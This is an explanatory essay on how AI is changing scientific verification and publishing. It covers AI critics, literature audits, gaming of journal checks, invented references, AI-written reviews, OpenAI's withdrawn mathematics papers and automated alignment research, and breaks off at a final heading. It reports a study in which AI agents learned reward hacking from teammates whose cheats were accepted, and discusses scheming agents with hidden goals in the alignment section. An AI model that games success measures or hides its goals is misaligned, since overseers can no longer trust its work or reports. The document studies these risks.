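Many AI pipelines already include a critic, an AI agent that is supposed to reject bad claims before a person sees them. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether such pipelines work. Five models judged simulated statistical experiments, biomedical claims and the novelty of ideas. The main measure was the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

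Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often answered "uncertain". In many conditions the false discovery rate was undefined, as happens when a critic accepts nothing. GPT-5.4, by contrast, accepted nearly every claim, and 75% of the claims it accepted were false. That figure depends largely on the mix of claims in the test, because a critic that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it receives. Having the models repeatedly refine their own work raised the false discovery rate for all of them.

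"Uncertain" can be the right answer when the evidence is thin, and it is better than a confident mistake. But someone else still has to check the claim. Discarding every claim the critic marks uncertain would lose many true ones, and keeping them all would make the critic's check useless for those claims.

A reviewer from a different model family might catch more errors, since some of these models approved too little and another too much, so they can't all have shared the same faults. That evidence is only indirect, because combining a critic that is usually unsure with one that usually approves doesn't make a good critic. The audit of AI agents' papers allows a small direct comparison between a judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Anthropic's judge caught at most one bad paper that OpenAI's had passed, and mainly cast doubt on that judge's verdicts. A different method, such as the audit's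 number-tracing program, may help more than a different developer's model.

Feedback from an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily bring researchers closer to the truth. City Journal describes an experiment in which 150 Claude agents answered questions about the same stock-exchange data. Some of their answers were opposite because the agents measured things differently. "Trading volume", for example, can mean dollars or shares. AI peer review led to some revisions but not to agreement. The agents did converge when researchers showed them leading papers on similar questions, because they often copied the papers' methods. Someone who saw only the final answers might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

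AI agents can learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

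If that happens, an AI reviewer could catch the first cheat and still fail to stop the next. The agents' errors could also become correlated during a project, even if they started out independent. Hiding rejected work from the other agents might help, and so might using a reviewer that never shares a workspace with the authors, but both measures would need testing.

### An audit of everything

Despite these problems, AI could make it affordable to check the whole literature for the first time. Software such as ImageTwin and Proofig already scans millions of figures for duplication and manipulation. Kaurov and Oreskes expected in 2025 that AI systems with access to full texts and enough computing power would soon allow a global audit of published research. They predicted that it would find some fraud and much more routine work with ordinary errors. Brodeur and Barbarioli write in *The Replication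 Engine* that earlier large-scale efforts failed because they needed large numbers of specialists. They hope that funders could use machine audits to direct money towards sound findings.

This is plausible because it costs an average of about $365 for people to reproduce one economics study, according to a figure cited by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, whereas Xu and Yang's workflow needs minutes of computer time.

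People would have to sort the checker's results. Scientists produce more than 10 million studies and other publications a year, according to The New York Times. At the rates in the first row of the table above, a checker would flag about 1.2 million of them, nearly a million wrongly. If each flag took three hours to assess, the job would occupy about 2,000 people full-time. That is a small share of the world's scientists, but they would have to come from every field, and someone would have to pay them.

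AI audits of whole collections of papers have already begun. 程 describes one in which a US company's AI agents tried to reproduce the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims, and at least 80% in only eight. Some of the failures came from missing files or outdated software, and four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available. Others were more serious. One paper's claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

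*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers in many reasonable ways. On average, only 25% of the analyses supported a paper's claim about the direction of an effect. But the agents had reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, and for some papers they had to use different data. For claims that the agents had reproduced and whose original analysis they could identify, support was 81% with the authors' choices, 64% after one of those choices was changed and 47% after three or more were. Many of these findings depend on the authors' choices, but the 25% figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of finance papers are wrong. According to the study, hardly any result would survive every defensible analysis.

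Headlines may leave out such qualifications. Kaurov and Oreskes worry that people will use an audit's findings in disinformation campaigns, especially because an AI auditor may look impartial. They urge scientists to take the lead, because an anti-science group or a company could run the audit first. The astrophysics audit suggests that they were right to worry, since the claim of 872 major errors was spreading before specialists had examined most of the list.

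### When authors aim at the checks

Journals could use the same checks to decide what to publish. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) accepts AI for what she calls integrity filtering, which tests whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example by looking for fake citations or confirming that the code gives the reported results. She objects to epistemic filtering, in which a journal treats signs of rigour such as preregistration or robustness as measures of scientific value. Once these signs determine which papers get attention, authors will work on producing them and neglect things that are harder to detect, such as better theory.

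A filter can also reject good work. Hullman suggests that requiring consistent gains under all test conditions might have discouraged early research on large language models, whose gains were uneven. Having people make the final decision doesn't solve this, because busy reviewers tend to rely on whatever the software highlights. Hullman wants developers of review tools to state what each signal is meant to indicate, which decision it should inform and how authors might adapt to it.

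*The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models what happens when authors can run the journal's checker themselves. If half of all papers are good, and the checker passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, then three-quarters of the papers that pass are good. But if every author can easily change whatever the checker flags, all the papers pass, and readers can't use a pass to tell good papers from bad ones.

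In the model, these changes affect only the result of the check, not the quality of the paper. That assumption is realistic for a paper with a dull question and tidy robustness tables. It is too pessimistic about real mistakes, because correcting a coding error before submission improves the paper. In the February 2026 blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Hullman describes routinely using Refine before submitting papers and finding even its subtle objections useful. Integrity checks therefore keep much of their value when authors aim to pass them, as long as the only practical way to pass is to fix the problem.

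Robustness checks are more vulnerable. Economists usually support a result by showing that it survives several other analyses, which reassures readers partly because each analysis used to take work. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres estimated how AI changes this in a 2026 working paper, summarised by dyb in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. An AI agent took 14 minutes to do a reanalysis that took the fastest human team 40 hours, making it about 172 times faster. They calculated that a journal that used to accept 50 checks per paper would now need about 7,000 to keep the proportion of false findings down to 5%. They use this absurd number to argue that journals should request a different kind of evidence, and don't propose it as a rule.

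Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, gives a simpler model that shows why the number rises. In it, a journal requires five favourable analyses. Each analysis has a 50% chance of favouring a true claim and a 5% chance of favouring a false one, independently of the others. An author who runs 20 analyses of a false claim will find five favourable ones only about 0.3% of the time. An author who runs 200 will succeed 97% of the time, and the published table will look the same. In that case, a reader who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise it to only 51% after seeing the five favourable analyses.

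Sekeres's remedy is to let the editor choose the analyses at random from a list fixed in advance. If the editor draws five and requires at least two to be favourable, 81% of true claims and about 2% of false ones will pass, however many analyses the author has run. An AI agent could do this audit cheaply. The audit would also be easier to trust than an AI reviewer's opinion of the paper, because anyone could rerun the five analyses.

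The model simplifies by treating the analyses as independent, since analyses of one dataset often share the same faults. Sekeres also acknowledges that it doesn't cover authors who choose the hypothesis, or draw up the list, with the audit in mind. If the data are public, an author could have an AI agent run every analysis privately and then register a list on which the claim does well. Random audits are therefore safest when the author must commit to the list before anyone collects the data.

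## What is happening to journals, preprint servers and conferences

Editors and reviewers need time to organise checks such as random audits. They have had far more papers to handle since researchers began writing with language models.

### More papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much more researchers write once they start using these models. They studied 2.1 million papers from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). These are preprint servers, websites where researchers post papers before peer review. The team used a program to flag abstracts with wording typical of AI. They counted authors as adopters from their first flagged abstract and compared their output with that of similar authors who had none. Adoption was associated with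 an increase in output of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't present these figures as proof that AI caused the increase. Someone writing many papers for other reasons has more chances of being flagged, so a busy period may cause the apparent adoption rather than follow it. But the program misses authors who edit AI text heavily, and some of them end up in the comparison group, which would make the estimates too low.

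Some of the extra papers come from researchers who previously struggled to write in English. Output rose most, by between 43% and 89%, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. But editors also lost a rough guide to quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers with no sign of AI, but with a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and universities, which would hurt many of the researchers whom AI has helped.

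Their data end in June 2024, before AI agents could run whole studies. Growth since then has been much faster. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years. The second took two years, the doubling time in the fast-growth case of the theory section's model of uncorrected papers. If the earlier trend had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. Even if every author had newly adopted a language model, and this had raised submissions by 36%, the total would have been only about 33,600. Newer tools must have had a larger effect, or many more people must be submitting, or both.

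### A limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three active submissions (Avasthi, 2026). Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Volunteers do much of the moderating, and September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

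arXiv's limit on submissions may have only a small effect. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. It also doesn't stop people who submit only one or two poor papers each. Any effect will be hard to measure because arXiv introduced the limit in every subject at once.

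Avasthi objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. The complaint is fair for a careful laboratory that produces three good papers in a month. But moderators can't tell which papers are careful without reading them, and they no longer have enough time to do that. The limit is easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

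### Invented references

Invented references are the easiest AI errors to count, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the same three servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references also fail this search because they contain misprints or cite obscure sources, so the team measured how much the failure rate had risen since before language models became common.

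By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. An average arXiv paper has about 30 references, so 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. Zhao and colleagues project about 147,000 invented references across the four collections for 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, so the problem doesn't come mainly from a small group producing worthless papers.

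Moderators and journals kept out some of the invented references. The rate of invented references was several times higher in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected than in those they accepted. But moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and about 79% of the invented references got through. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there. Journals in the top tenth by impact had fewer than the rest, but among most other journals prestige made no consistent difference.

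Conferences have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues cite two reports by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, of 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and more than 50 at ICLR 2026. The rate of invented references in biomedicine has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Many of them are in review articles, which committees use to write clinical guidelines.

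An invented reference shows that no author looked up the source, though it doesn't make the paper's own results false. It can also mislead later authors who try to check it, because Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite even if it has never found the works themselves. An invented paper can therefore get its own entry, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these. Their method accepted any title that several papers had cited, so it would miss an invented reference that had been copied often enough.

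Newer models have largely stopped inventing references. A 2023 study found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing that the best models' rate of fake references is at or close to zero.

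The rate of invented references in published papers was still rising in August 2025. Models were improving, but more authors were using them, and not always the best ones. Ma argues that better models can't solve such problems alone, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones. The argument is weaker for invented references than for most errors, since a journal's software can look up every title on submission. Real references that don't support the claims attached to them are a harder problem. Zhao and colleagues consider these more common, and there is still no reliable way to detect them. As invented references disappear, editors will also lose an easy way to recognise a paper whose authors didn't check it.

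### AI-written reviews

Reviewers use AI too. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, and *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) puts the number at more than 15,000. The conference had 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews, according to Liu and colleagues. If the AI-written reviews were spread at random, about 60% of papers with four reviews would have received at least one, and about 20% would have received two or more.

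These counts rely on software that detects AI-written text, and it can make mistakes. It also can't distinguish reviewers who read the paper carefully and had AI write up their comments from those who never opened it. There are signs that many reviewers put in too little effort. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites research in which AI-assisted reviews tended to be shallower and were more common among reviewers who had little confidence in their judgement and submitted close to the deadline. Typical faults include fake citations, long but vague comments and nonsensical suggestions about methods.

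Two AI reviews of a paper are less useful than two human ones because they overlap more. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms in reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. Some of the overlap may reflect real faults that any competent reader would find. But if three AI reviewers make the same objection, an editor shouldn't treat it as three independent opinions.

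In the same study, AI reviews contained more incorrect criticisms than those of the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. An editor with time to discard the mistakes could benefit from one AI review alongside several human ones. Editors can't allow for these mistakes if they don't know that AI wrote the review, which is a good reason to require disclosure.

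Conferences disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. In computer architecture, ISCA 2026 bans it, while ASPLOS 2026 allows it if reviewers disclose it, according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026). Bans are hard to enforce, and some reviewers use AI despite them.

### How overload can feed itself

Bergstrom and Gross (2026) argue in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that a rise in submissions can cause a further rise. When submissions increase, editors have to ask more of their best reviewers or recruit worse ones, so reviews become less accurate. Weaker papers then have a better chance of being accepted, so more researchers submit them to journals they would otherwise have avoided.

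Their model has one elite journal and a second journal that accepts everything else. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are. An author who submits to the elite journal loses *c*, which includes the delay if it rejects the paper, and gains *v* if it publishes the paper. An author submits if the chance of acceptance is at least *c*/*v*. The elite journal sets its standard so that it accepts exactly as many papers as it has room for.

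The table shows the share of authors who submit, calculated from the model's equations. It assumes that the journal can publish 20% of a field's papers, and that an author's judgement of a paper and a reviewer's score both contain errors as large as the typical variation in quality between papers.

| Value of publication | Original review error | Review error doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the cost of submitting | 55% | 66% |
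| 10 times the cost of submitting | 74% | 90% |

If AI halves the burden of submitting, the share rises from 55% to 74%. If the extra work then doubles the reviewers' errors, the share rises to 90%. The journal still publishes the same number of papers, but reviewers have over 60% more to read than at the start. AI probably can't halve the whole burden, because it doesn't shorten the delay after a rejection. Bergstrom and Gross didn't build the model with AI in mind.

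The model also assumes that overload makes reviews less accurate, which is plausible, but Bergstrom and Gross didn't measure it. They treat each paper's quality as fixed, so the model leaves out authors who use AI to improve a paper before submitting it. It also doesn't imply that published papers always get worse, since less accurate reviewing can leave readers better or worse off.

Liu and colleagues' model, described in the theory section, concerns reviewers who choose to judge superficially. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, reviewing can deteriorate even if every reviewer is trying hard, so urging reviewers to be conscientious wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

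The overload began before ChatGPT existed. The number of papers has grown by about 5% a year since 1952, faster than the number of university staff, and editors in many fields were by then having more trouble finding reviewers. Everyone interviewed for *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of AI in peer review, described a system already under strain, and some thought the overload tempted reviewers to use AI. If they are right, AI-written reviews are partly a result of the overload and not only a cause of further decline. Surveys and counts of reviews can't separate cause from result. A conference could learn more by assigning reviewers at random to different workloads and comparing how many known errors they find.

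### Cheap checks and slow replication

Even a journal with enough good reviewers would publish claims that nobody had tested on new data. Briggs expects replication to fall behind as AI makes other checks easier. Briggs also thinks AI will at first make it harder to know which claims to trust, because researchers will be able to try many theories as well as many analyses and publish the combination that looks best. According to a figure Briggs cites for the social sciences, published estimates that are statistically significant are already about three times as large as those from replications.

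Briggs nonetheless expects much of the new research to be good, and thinks it would be a mistake to treat it all as spam and simply make authors pay for reviews. Journals currently certify that work is sound and also decide what deserves attention, and Briggs would separate these jobs. Papers, data and code would be stored in open archives, and different communities would build their own rankings. One ranking could list the unreplicated papers that influential work relies on most, so that funders know what to test first.

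If Briggs is right that data collection will be the bottleneck, laboratories will probably build up longer lists of untested ideas. That isn't necessarily bad, because a group that tests the best 20 of 200 ideas may learn more than one that has only 20 and tests them all. The danger for our doctor is that someone writes up one of the 180 untested ideas as though experiments on cells had already confirmed it.

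Experiments that run entirely on computers largely avoid this bottleneck. Two researchers, Queen and Zou, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models, while SCORE needed 865 researchers to study a few hundred claims about people. Queen and Zou found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. An effect that weakened or disappeared may have been real in the models that existed when it was published, so these results aren't failed replications in the usual sense.

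### Venues that are adapting

Some journals and conferences are adding reviewing capacity instead of only limiting submissions. The AAAI conference generated AI reviews for all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting. The medical journal *NEJM AI* uses AI reviewers in a fast-track process. The 45 scientists' assessment of AI criticisms suggests that such reviews can add something useful, as long as people keep reviewing the papers too.

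Another way to address the shortage is to pay reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross point out that because reviewers are unpaid, journals can't raise wages to attract more of them. In recent experiments, modest payments sped up peer review, at least in the short run, but a journal that starts paying may find it hard to get volunteers again. Journals can also save work by sharing reviews. *PLOS Biology* lets authors take their reviews to another journal, so a rejected paper doesn't need new reviewers each time.

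Editors can reject more papers without review. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, this helps authors, readers and reviewers when there is only one elite journal. It works less well when several journals share the same reviewers, because each journal gets the full benefit of a review but shares the harm of tiring out the reviewer with the other journals. Journals in the same field would therefore do better to agree on a common policy.

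Narrower rules may do less harm to good authors than a general cap. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not passed peer review, because AI had made papers without new results so easy to write. The rule does not affect papers that report new experiments. arXiv has also introduced its first sanctions for invented references, according to The Decoder.

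Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" alongside the usual text, listing each claim with the evidence and assumptions behind it. A reviewer could then check the support for one claim at a time instead of reconstructing the argument from prose. The blueprint exists only as a prototype, and authors would have to do extra work. That work might discourage some careless submissions, unless AI becomes able to produce convincing blueprints as easily as papers.

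## A public case: errors in OpenAI's mathematics release

In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in one day, far more than specialists could read. It withdrew the first faulty ones the next day, whereas journals often take years to withdraw a paper.

### Three papers withdrawn

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems on the code-sharing site GitHub. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced them after trying about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

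The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, such as writing a plus instead of a minus. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three, on a question in algebraic geometry, is dated 18 September. If the model finished it then, the error went unnoticed for 18 days inside the company and for about a day in public.

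OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated an old citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). On 10 October, Leech and colleagues still counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs. They consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

金融界 does not name whoever found the sign error. If an outside mathematician found it, publication exposed an error that OpenAI's own checks had missed. If OpenAI found it with its own software, the company could perhaps have run the same check before publishing.

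### Why the correction was quick

OpenAI could act quickly because it owned the whole collection. Unlike a journal editor, it had no outside authors to persuade and no university investigation to wait for. It also had little to lose by withdrawing three of its 722 papers, whereas a researcher whose only famous result was at stake might have fought as hard as Liebig did.

The correction also reached the two dependent papers, a step that often fails in journals. Reference lists are a poor guide to which papers a correction affects, because authors also cite work as background or to disagree with it. For example, four other papers in the release cite the release's main theorem on the Riemann zeta function. If that theorem had failed, the citations alone would not have shown how many of the four had failed with it. A dependency record lists only the earlier results that a paper's argument needs.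 With such records, a program can find every paper that depends on a faulty result, directly or through other papers. Someone then has to check whether each of those papers can do without the faulty result.

OpenAI's records were incomplete, since some of the 14 revisions had to make dependencies clearer. OpenAI also can't correct or withdraw other people's papers outside the collection. Leech and colleagues point to one such paper, a follow-up to the zeta theorem that appeared within days.

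OpenAI records withdrawals and revisions in a public log, and each withdrawn manuscript comes with an explanation of the error. That is more than many journals provide. An author who used the same construction elsewhere can see which step to check.

The release also attracted far more expert attention than most papers do. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that more than three dozen mathematicians told The Verge how they reacted to it. Once someone points out a wrong sign, anyone with the right training can redo the calculation and get the same answer. That leaves much less room for dispute than there was over ego depletion, whose defenders could argue that the replication had used the wrong task.

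### What Lean checks

A complete formal proof in Lean would almost certainly have exposed the sign error before publication, because Lean checks every step. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from results already proved.

According to Signal Desk, OpenAI had formal proofs for 300 main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The argument with the sign error presumably had no complete formal proof, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. It is harder to tell whether the two dependent papers had formal proofs, because Lean can check that a theorem follows from an earlier result even if that result is only assumed. Such a proof would have passed without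 establishing the theorem.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's review of an earlier OpenAI release, describes how gaps can hide in a formal proof. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and everything built on that step then goes through. Some commands also hand part of the checking to other software, which readers then have to trust as well. These shortcuts are easy to find by searching the files, and the ten main proofs in the earlier release used neither.

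Checking that the formal statement means what the paper claims is harder. A proof can be valid but prove the wrong theorem. For example, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all whole numbers that are both even and odd, because no such number exists. A contradiction hidden in a long list of technical conditions has the same effect. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that looks right on the page may mean something else in Lean.

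On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release match the original problems. Confirming this takes much less work than checking the proofs. The zeta paper is 199 pages long and proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A specialist can read those nine lines and let Lean check the proof. Statements that need many new definitions take longer to check, because an error in any definition changes the theorem.

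### How many errors remain

The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the 722 papers, but they reflect only the errors found in a day. The true share of faulty papers could be much higher, partly because the model tried so many problems. If OpenAI's checks before release wrongly passed a flawed proof for 1% of the problems the model had failed to solve, about 37 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would be wrong. Nearly all of them would be among the results without formal proofs. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why readers need to know how many problems the model tried.

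The risk of error is higher when a paper relies on other unconfirmed papers. The release includes a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new papers in the release, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed either. If each of the three papers had a 5% chance of a fatal gap, independently of the others, the proof would have about a 14% chance of failing. Formalising the papers that many others rely on would therefore do the most good.

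Mathematicians could estimate how many errors remain without reading everything. Suppose two teams separately check the same 100 manuscripts, chosen at random from those without formal proofs. One team finds serious errors in 12 manuscripts and the other in 10, and six manuscripts are on both lists. The second team caught half of the first team's 12, so it probably catches about half of all manuscripts with serious errors. Since it found 10, there are probably about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so they probably missed about four. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same errors, so it would be better not to use two copies of one AI model as the two teams.

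Outsiders could not rerun the model. This matters less in mathematics than in other fields, because anyone can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. But it does make similar mistakes harder to look for. For example, only OpenAI can test directly whether the model often loses a sign in a certain kind of construction. The company published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten results.

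### Objections to releasing so much at once

In a statement on 7 October, the Human Mathematics Association, an independent group of professional mathematicians, objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It called the release of more than 700 documents at once a display of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, reposted the statement.

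Other mathematicians worried about checking the papers. 金融界 reports that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University found the results astonishing overall, but said people would have to check tens of thousands of pages and that peer review had disappeared from the process. Reading ten pages every day, one person would need about five and a half years to finish 20,000 pages. Hundreds of people could share the work, but only a few specialists can judge some of the papers. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one error had brought down three papers, and suspected that people would find more.

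An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix. The spokesperson added that research manuscripts always go through such a process. This is a reasonable response about errors, and OpenAI did what it describes, but it doesn't address the complaint about volume. OpenAI chose how many papers to publish, and other people have to do much of the work of understanding them.

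Publishing 20 papers a week would have spread the work over about eight months. But OpenAI had already announced that it had many results, and until it published them, mathematicians risked spending months on problems the model had solved. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence wanted the results out as soon as possible. The group, which has nine unpaid members, says it formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board and they decided to set up an independent group instead. Releasing everything quickly is easier to defend than leaving so much of the checking to volunteers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to fund workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results, which could help if the money also pays for checking.

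OpenAI followed only some of the group's advice. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which appeared a week before the release, asks companies to deposit results in archives that no AI company controls and that record every later change. OpenAI used its own repository, though it says it is exploring community-hosted alternatives. An independent archive need not slow down corrections. On arXiv, for example, authors can quickly withdraw a paper, but its earlier versions remain visible.

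The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use. OpenAI refused, arguing that it has to evaluate its internal models on mathematics and science to develop better tools for those fields. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why independent mathematicians couldn't have some access to the model to look for recurring errors.

Another objection is that many of these papers had no human author who understood them. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the problems the model solved, studied the relevant papers and found them full of baffling constructions and vague steps. Lean can establish that such a proof is valid, but a reader who understands the argument is more likely to notice that the formal statement is wrong or that another paper has misused the result. Harvard CMSA's *Report of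 Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians two weeks after the release, recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice and says that authors remain responsible for their claims even if they use formal proof or AI checking. Participants also wanted departments to give credit to people who turn verified AI proofs into readable mathematics, since few will do this work if it doesn't help them get a job.

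### What experimental fields could copy

Experimental fields could adopt dependency records too. Suppose the doctor's liver paper relies on a published method of scoring scars in images and on an earlier study of safe doses. If the scoring method is found to be faulty, an archive with dependency records could put a warning on the liver paper the same day. An AI pipeline could draft the list of dependencies from its own logs. Archives would have to share their records, since the scoring method and the liver paper may come from different publishers. The Harvard summit calls for connected, curated repositories in mathematics for much the same purpose.

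Deciding how to respond to the warning would be harder for an experiment than it was for OpenAI's proofs. A proof fails if it needs a false step that nobody can replace, so withdrawing the dependent papers was the obvious response. An experiment's conclusion may still be right after losing part of its support. The drug may have worked so well that any sensible scoring method would show it, so the warning should lead to a new analysis instead of an automatic withdrawal.

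Archives could also label each paper with the checks it has passed. The catalogue of OpenAI's results marks those with formal proofs, and a biology archive could show whether anyone has rerun a paper's code or repeated its experiment in another laboratory. AI companies that publish experimental findings in bulk could report how many hypotheses their systems tested, as OpenAI did with its 4,000 problems. This number would matter even more in biology than in mathematics, because some ineffective drugs will appear to work by chance and no program can check an experiment the way Lean checks a proof.

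## The argument applied to AI safety research done by AI

If the doctor's liver drug doesn't work, patients will fail to improve and somebody will eventually notice. AI developers may not get a similar chance to correct mistakes in AI safety research. Much of that research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. If researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable system is aligned, they may discover the mistake only after the deployed system has done serious harm.

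Developers nevertheless plan to give AI systems much of this work. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio covers all of OpenAI's research, not only safety. The company hopes to have an automated researcher that can set its own questions by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in June that people need tools to verify AI systems' work, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

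### Four premises

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this plan could end with a developer confidently deploying a dangerous system. They generously assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They also set aside the possibility that the agents fail to find a solution and everyone knows it. They worry about research that looks convincing but is wrong, even though nobody has sabotaged it.

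Under the plan they criticise, people and today's agents study the next agent and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. People do less of the research with each generation.

1. The developer needs an assessment that shows low risk and is also well calibrated, so that if it puts the risk at 1%, the risk really is about 1%.
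2. Producing such an assessment involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from this judgement will make errors that reviewers miss, and these will probably be harder to spot than the errors in human research.
4. Developers can't rely on later experience to expose the errors, because the experience could be a catastrophe.

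Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to.

The second premise matters most. Bowkis and colleagues call the tasks in question "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is crisp if experts can verify the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rules. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgements of the results tend to go wrong in the same way, so asking more people doesn't help much.

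Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers can't directly test what a powerful system would do in a situation where it could cause a disaster. Instead they test its honesty, look for warning signs inside the network, and try techniques on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what these results imply about the powerful system. Research on making AI more capable has less of this difficulty, because a developer can train a model, measure its performance and try again.

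### Wrong results and wrong combinations

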